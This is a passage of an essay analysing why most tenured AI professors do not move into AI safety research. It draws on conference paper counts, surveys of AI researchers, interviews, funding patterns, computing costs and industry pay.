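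The Fields Medal may have mattered to Tsimerman as well. For about two years before the award, he gave up what he called "fun side projects" to concentrate on results that would impress the committee. A tenure review might encourage similar caution, but after winning the medal he no longer had that reason to be cautious. Even while competing for it, he co-wrote a 2025 paper on ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. In September 2026 he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bypass academic peer review to publish ideas as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

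## Surveys, interviews and field counts on academics who stayed out of AI safety

The nine people in the previous section all took up AI safety, but most tenured AI researchers have not. It is harder to find out why they haven't, because few academics write essays about a field they never entered. Counts of papers give a rough idea of how many professors to expect to enter the field, and surveys record what AI researchers think of the risk. These sources don't identify who has tenure, so they provide only indirect evidence on job security.

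### How much AI research is about safety

The newest count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a forum post with public data. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. A language model classified them by reading their titles and abstracts. Papers on advanced AI systems and misalignment counted as AI safety, while reliability, truthfulness and fairness had their own categories. By this definition, AI safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

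In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some conferences on language and on AI ethics, and found a similar rise, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva's definition of AI safety includes research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Both counts used language models to apply a blurry definition, so they may share some errors, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a rise.

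A wider definition gives a larger share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covered only generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, found that about 14% of university papers and about 20% of company papers were on "safety and reliability".

Of the 2,328 safety papers in the forum post's count, 657 are on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works internally. Another 457 are on training models to behave as intended, 298 on making them resistant to inputs designed to fool them, and 286 on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A professor can work in any of these areas without believing that AI might escape human control. Only 34 are on scheming and deception, the subject Brandt is considering.

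Some of the growth may also come from researchers who add a topic close to their earlier work and call it AI safety. For example, a researcher who used to test whether small changes to a picture could fool an image classifier may now test whether odd prompts can fool a chatbot.

None of these counts shows how many professors are involved. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 20,690 authors on 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics, but conference authors include many students and company staff. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* names several dozen academics, but it is a guide for applicants and doesn't try to list everyone. The true number is probably in the hundreds. The forum post counted 999 safety papers at the two conferences in 2026. If 70% of those papers had one professor as an author, and each professor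 appeared on two papers, about 350 professors took part. Both assumptions are guesses, and many of the 350 would have only one or two students working on the subject.

### How many professors one should expect to enter

Whether it is surprising that most tenured AI professors stayed out of AI safety depends on how many would have entered if nothing in particular had stopped them. As an illustration, suppose that two thirds of 1,000 tenured AI professors, or 667, each start one new topic within five years, in line with what Tripodi and colleagues found for the years just after tenure. If AI safety's share of new topics equals its share of papers in 2026, 55 professors would enter the field, almost none of them switching completely, and 945 would stay out.

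| Basis for AI safety's share of new topics | Share | Entrants per 1,000 professors |
|---|---|---|
| Three conferences, 2019 | 0.3% | 2 |
| Two conferences, 2026, without the four largest areas | about 2.2% | 15 |
| Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% | 43 |
| Two conferences, 2026 | 8.3% | 55 |

The second row excludes interpretability, alignment training, robustness and red-teaming. It is based on the assumption that the other areas made up 27% of safety papers in 2026, the same share as over the whole period. It comes closest to counting the professors who take up the more unusual parts of the field.

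Even at the highest rate, about 19 in 20 professors would stay out of AI safety if it had no barriers of its own. AI is a large subject, and a robotics professor who never works on safety needs no more explanation than one who never works on translation.

However, a field's share of papers is a poor measure of its share of new topics when the field is growing. Suppose half of all AI papers continue old topics, and 4% of those are on safety. For safety to reach 8.3% overall, it must make up 12.6% of the papers on new topics, which would mean 84 entrants instead of 55. The calculation is also partly circular. If worries about their reputation kept professors out of AI safety in 2019, those worries also reduced the number of safety papers and therefore the base rate.

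Low rates of entry into AI safety make any effect of tenure hard to detect. Suppose tenure doubles the share of professors who enter within five years, from 2.75% to 5.5%. A study of 300 tenured and 300 untenured professors would probably not find a statistically significant difference.

An academic can also face several barriers at once, which limits the effect of removing any one of them. Suppose half of 1,000 professors think the problem is serious, half of those see something useful they could do about it, and half of those can find the students and money. If a fifth of the remaining 125 hold back for fear of losing their jobs, 100 enter the field. Tenure would raise that to 125. If 80% of the professors thought the problem was serious, instead of half, 160 would enter even without tenure.

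### Disbelief in the risk

In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

Respondents named only their top worry, so the results don't show how many thought the risk was real. An older survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), shows that people can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something else. In it, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 10% when the question specified that people had failed to control the AI, which is odd because that is only one way AI could cause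 such an outcome. Among those who rated a list of concerns, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information.

Both surveys may misrepresent the profession. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4% and says that they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts was defending its own survey against a rival, but with a response rate that low, the results could be skewed if one side was even modestly more likely to reply. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in AI Impacts' survey, said he regretted doing so because it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen.

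*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides more recent evidence on academics in particular. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI and got 111 responses, about two thirds from academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics were divided on two skeptical statements, leaning slightly toward agreement. They averaged 3.27 on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 3.18 on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

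Yet the same academics averaged 3.95 on whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Academics can agree with that statement much more easily than they can change their own research. Field also found that safety researchers were far more worried than academics, but the safety group probably had only seven members, since its averages are all multiples of one seventh.

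Some researchers may accept the argument but see no hurry. AAAI (2025), an association of AI researchers, surveyed its community and received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly in academia. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Bengio gave similar reasons for staying out of AI safety before 2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since all these surveys, and researchers' forecasts can change quickly. AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds of AI outperforming people at every task by 2060 when surveyed in 2022, and by 2047 when surveyed in 2023.

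In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, senior researchers were only slightly less likely than respondents overall to give at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The share was 57.8% among all respondents, 56.3% among those with at least 10,000 citations, and 48% among those with 20 or more years in their field. Most of this last group who work at universities presumably have tenure, so the academics with the most freedom to move into AI safety may be slightly less inclined to. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer the survey.

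Tenure could give a doubtful professor time to study the arguments about AI risk, which many have not done, though it cannot make anyone believe in the risk. Among the academics in Field's survey, 70% either had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The people least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried. But people who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it, and Bengio read a book on it without changing direction.

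### What interviews reveal

Vael Gates, who interviewed Duvenaud before his move, spoke to around 100 AI experts in 2022 about their views on AI risk. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers over more philosophical arguments. If that is right, each well-known professor who enters AI safety may make it easier for the next one to take the subject seriously.

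Field used 42 of Gates's transcripts to design the later survey. A language model extracted the main objections, and Field turned the top nine into statements for respondents to rate. Their topics include whether AGI is far away, whether people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, and whether safety work slows progress, but none of the statements mentions jobs, promotion or tenure.

That is only weak evidence that career risk was unimportant. The interviewees were responding to standard arguments for existential risk, so they would naturally have talked more about flaws in the arguments than about their own circumstances. Professors may also prefer to say that an argument is wrong than that they fear for their reputation. A more useful study would ask tenured professors who consider the problem very important why they work on something else. None of these surveys seems to have done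 so.

### Doubt that anyone can make progress

A professor can think a problem is important and still see no way to work on it. AI Impacts showed survey respondents an argument by Stuart Russell that a capable AI system with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other AI problems, and 30% thought it was less valuable. The problem was harder than other problems, according to 57%.

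Respondents were much more enthusiastic about safety research by other people, with 70% wanting society to prioritize it more. But the definition they saw included work on bias and on policies for sharing AI's benefits, so this result is weak evidence of their views about research on loss of control.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an older forum post, argued that a lack of concrete problems might be keeping out excellent researchers who already believed the subject was important. Commenters disagreed about the remedy. One pointed to a paper with several dozen project ideas. Another replied that researchers couldn't produce well-defined problems on demand while they were still looking for the right approach. A third worried that academics would choose problems they could publish on quickly and miss the real difficulty.

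This barrier has since fallen for much of the field. A newcomer to interpretability can now build on hundreds of conference papers, but the forum post's count includes only nine on how to keep control of an AI system that is trying to evade it. Much of the work on that subject appears in reports and blog posts instead, which a professor who relies on conferences for ideas may never see.

Tenure helps when a problem is slow or badly defined, because a professor can fail for several years and keep their job, but it does little for someone who sees no promising problem to work on.

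### Lack of fitting skills

AI professors already have most of the skills they need for the largest areas of AI safety. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which are also the usual way to test models elsewhere in machine learning. A computer scientist who moves into interpretability or red-teaming would therefore probably face a smaller pivot penalty than one who moves into biology. The academics in Field's study were unfamiliar with many safety concepts, but an experienced researcher can learn new terms far more quickly than she can learn to run experiments on large models.

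Skills explain more about professors outside computer science. A historian or lawyer who studies how institutions fail may have something to contribute, but will find few papers at these conferences that use familiar methods. Tenure gives them time to retrain or find a coauthor, which could make a real difference for them if they think the subject is worth the years it takes.

### Commitments to students and funders

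Brandt's students expect to finish their dissertations on medical scans, and the health agency that funds her expects the research it paid for. These commitments are a good reason not to change direction this year, but they explain less well why she would stay out of AI safety for long. Students graduate and grants end, so within five or six years she could replace most of her projects without breaking a promise.

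A tenured professor who moved into AI safety would have difficulty paying for the new work. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, so most organizations in the field depend on donors worried about advanced AI. A professor who has spent 15 years learning what one agency likes to fund loses the benefit of that knowledge when she moves. Tenure doesn't pay her students or replace the money she loses if a grant application is rejected.

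Students can also draw professors into AI safety. Applications to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years. Transformer reports that the demand for advisers has pushed some language researchers toward interpretability.

Suspicion from peers discourages academics from moving into AI safety. Krueger wrote that dubious claims on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field, led some established academics to regard its users as ignorant and overconfident. Tenure protects a professor's job from such opinions, but her reputation can still suffer.

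### Shortage of computing

Universities cannot afford to train the most advanced AI systems. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and they no longer disclose the training code or size of several of the largest. *Transformer* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and computing worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

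A professor can do a lot of safety research without training such a model. She can examine the inner workings of a smaller one that is free to download, or test a company's chatbot from outside. Some questions require access that only the company can give. Brandt would need it to find out whether a company's newest system hides its aims during training.

Tenure doesn't relieve the shortage of computing and access to companies' models. But the shortage also affects most other academic AI research, so by itself it could explain why a professor chooses another AI topic over safety only if safety research needs more computing or better access. The difference between universities and companies in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 14% against 20% of generative AI papers, is consistent with a modest effect of this kind. However, companies also have commercial reasons to make their products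 reliable, which may account for the whole difference.

### The pull of industry pay

AI professors can often earn far more at a company. The Becker Friedman Institute for Economics at the University of Chicago summarizes a study that used census and publication records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States for two decades. The share who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Earnings among the top 1% in industry grew from $595,000 to $1.94 million, adjusted for inflation, while top academic salaries grew from $301,000 to $392,000. Academics who left for good earned 63% more on average than similar people who changed jobs within academia.

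Young researchers moving to large, established firms account for most of the increase in departures. Tenure may be one reason older academics stay, since they would give up more job security by leaving. But they also tend to have families and settled teams, and companies may prefer to recruit younger researchers. An earlier report, CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages*, found little evidence that departures to industry had distorted the academic job market, and noted that many new PhD graduates were still interested in academic careers.

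High pay in industry is a better explanation for why academics leave universities than for why those who remain avoid AI safety. Companies hire safety researchers too, so a professor who wants a larger salary can still work in the field. Researchers who left academia published 65% fewer papers a year, so publication records might not show that a professor who joined a company's safety team had changed direction.

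Pay may have a subtler influence on professors who stay. A growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs. If Brandt earned a third of her income by advising a company that sells software for reading scans, switching her research to deceptive AI could cost her that money, and tenure would not replace it.

### Whether money was the missing condition

If a lack of research money was the main obstacle, new funding should bring in established academics who had stayed out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, offers professors funding for graduate students and postdocs who work on existential risks from AI. This funding covers one of the main costs that tenure does not. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced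 AI, including universities. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences also fund academic research on AI safety.

Most of the field's recent growth seems to have happened without funding dedicated to AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* had a connection to an AI safety organization or funder on the post's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or about 16%. Over the whole period, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy and eight credited the Future of Life Institute. The method misses some connections, and researchers without a listed connection may have had government or company grants, but most of them evidently did not need a specialist funder to start.

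Those who have stayed out may differ from the researchers who entered without special funding. The latter probably worked in areas close to their own, such as robustness, where their existing students and equipment were still useful. Someone like Brandt, who would have to hire new people, may need the money more. But Myers's study of targeted health grants suggests that funding would still mostly attract professors whose research was already close to the topic.

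Applications alone would not settle the question, because academics can relabel what they already do. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* predicted that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on its professors' existing research and add AI safety terms to its press releases. He thought funders would do better to judge specific projects.

A funding program could test whether grants draw professors into AI safety by comparing applicants who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed. Suppose 40 professors with no earlier safety papers fall on each side of the cut-off. If 30 of the winners and 28 of the others are publishing on AI safety three years later, the grants made little difference to who entered the field. If 30 of the winners but only ten of the others are, many of the winners would not have entered without the money. Recording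 which applicants had tenure would also show whether a grant does more for people whose jobs are secure, as Myers and Tham's survey suggested for risky projects.
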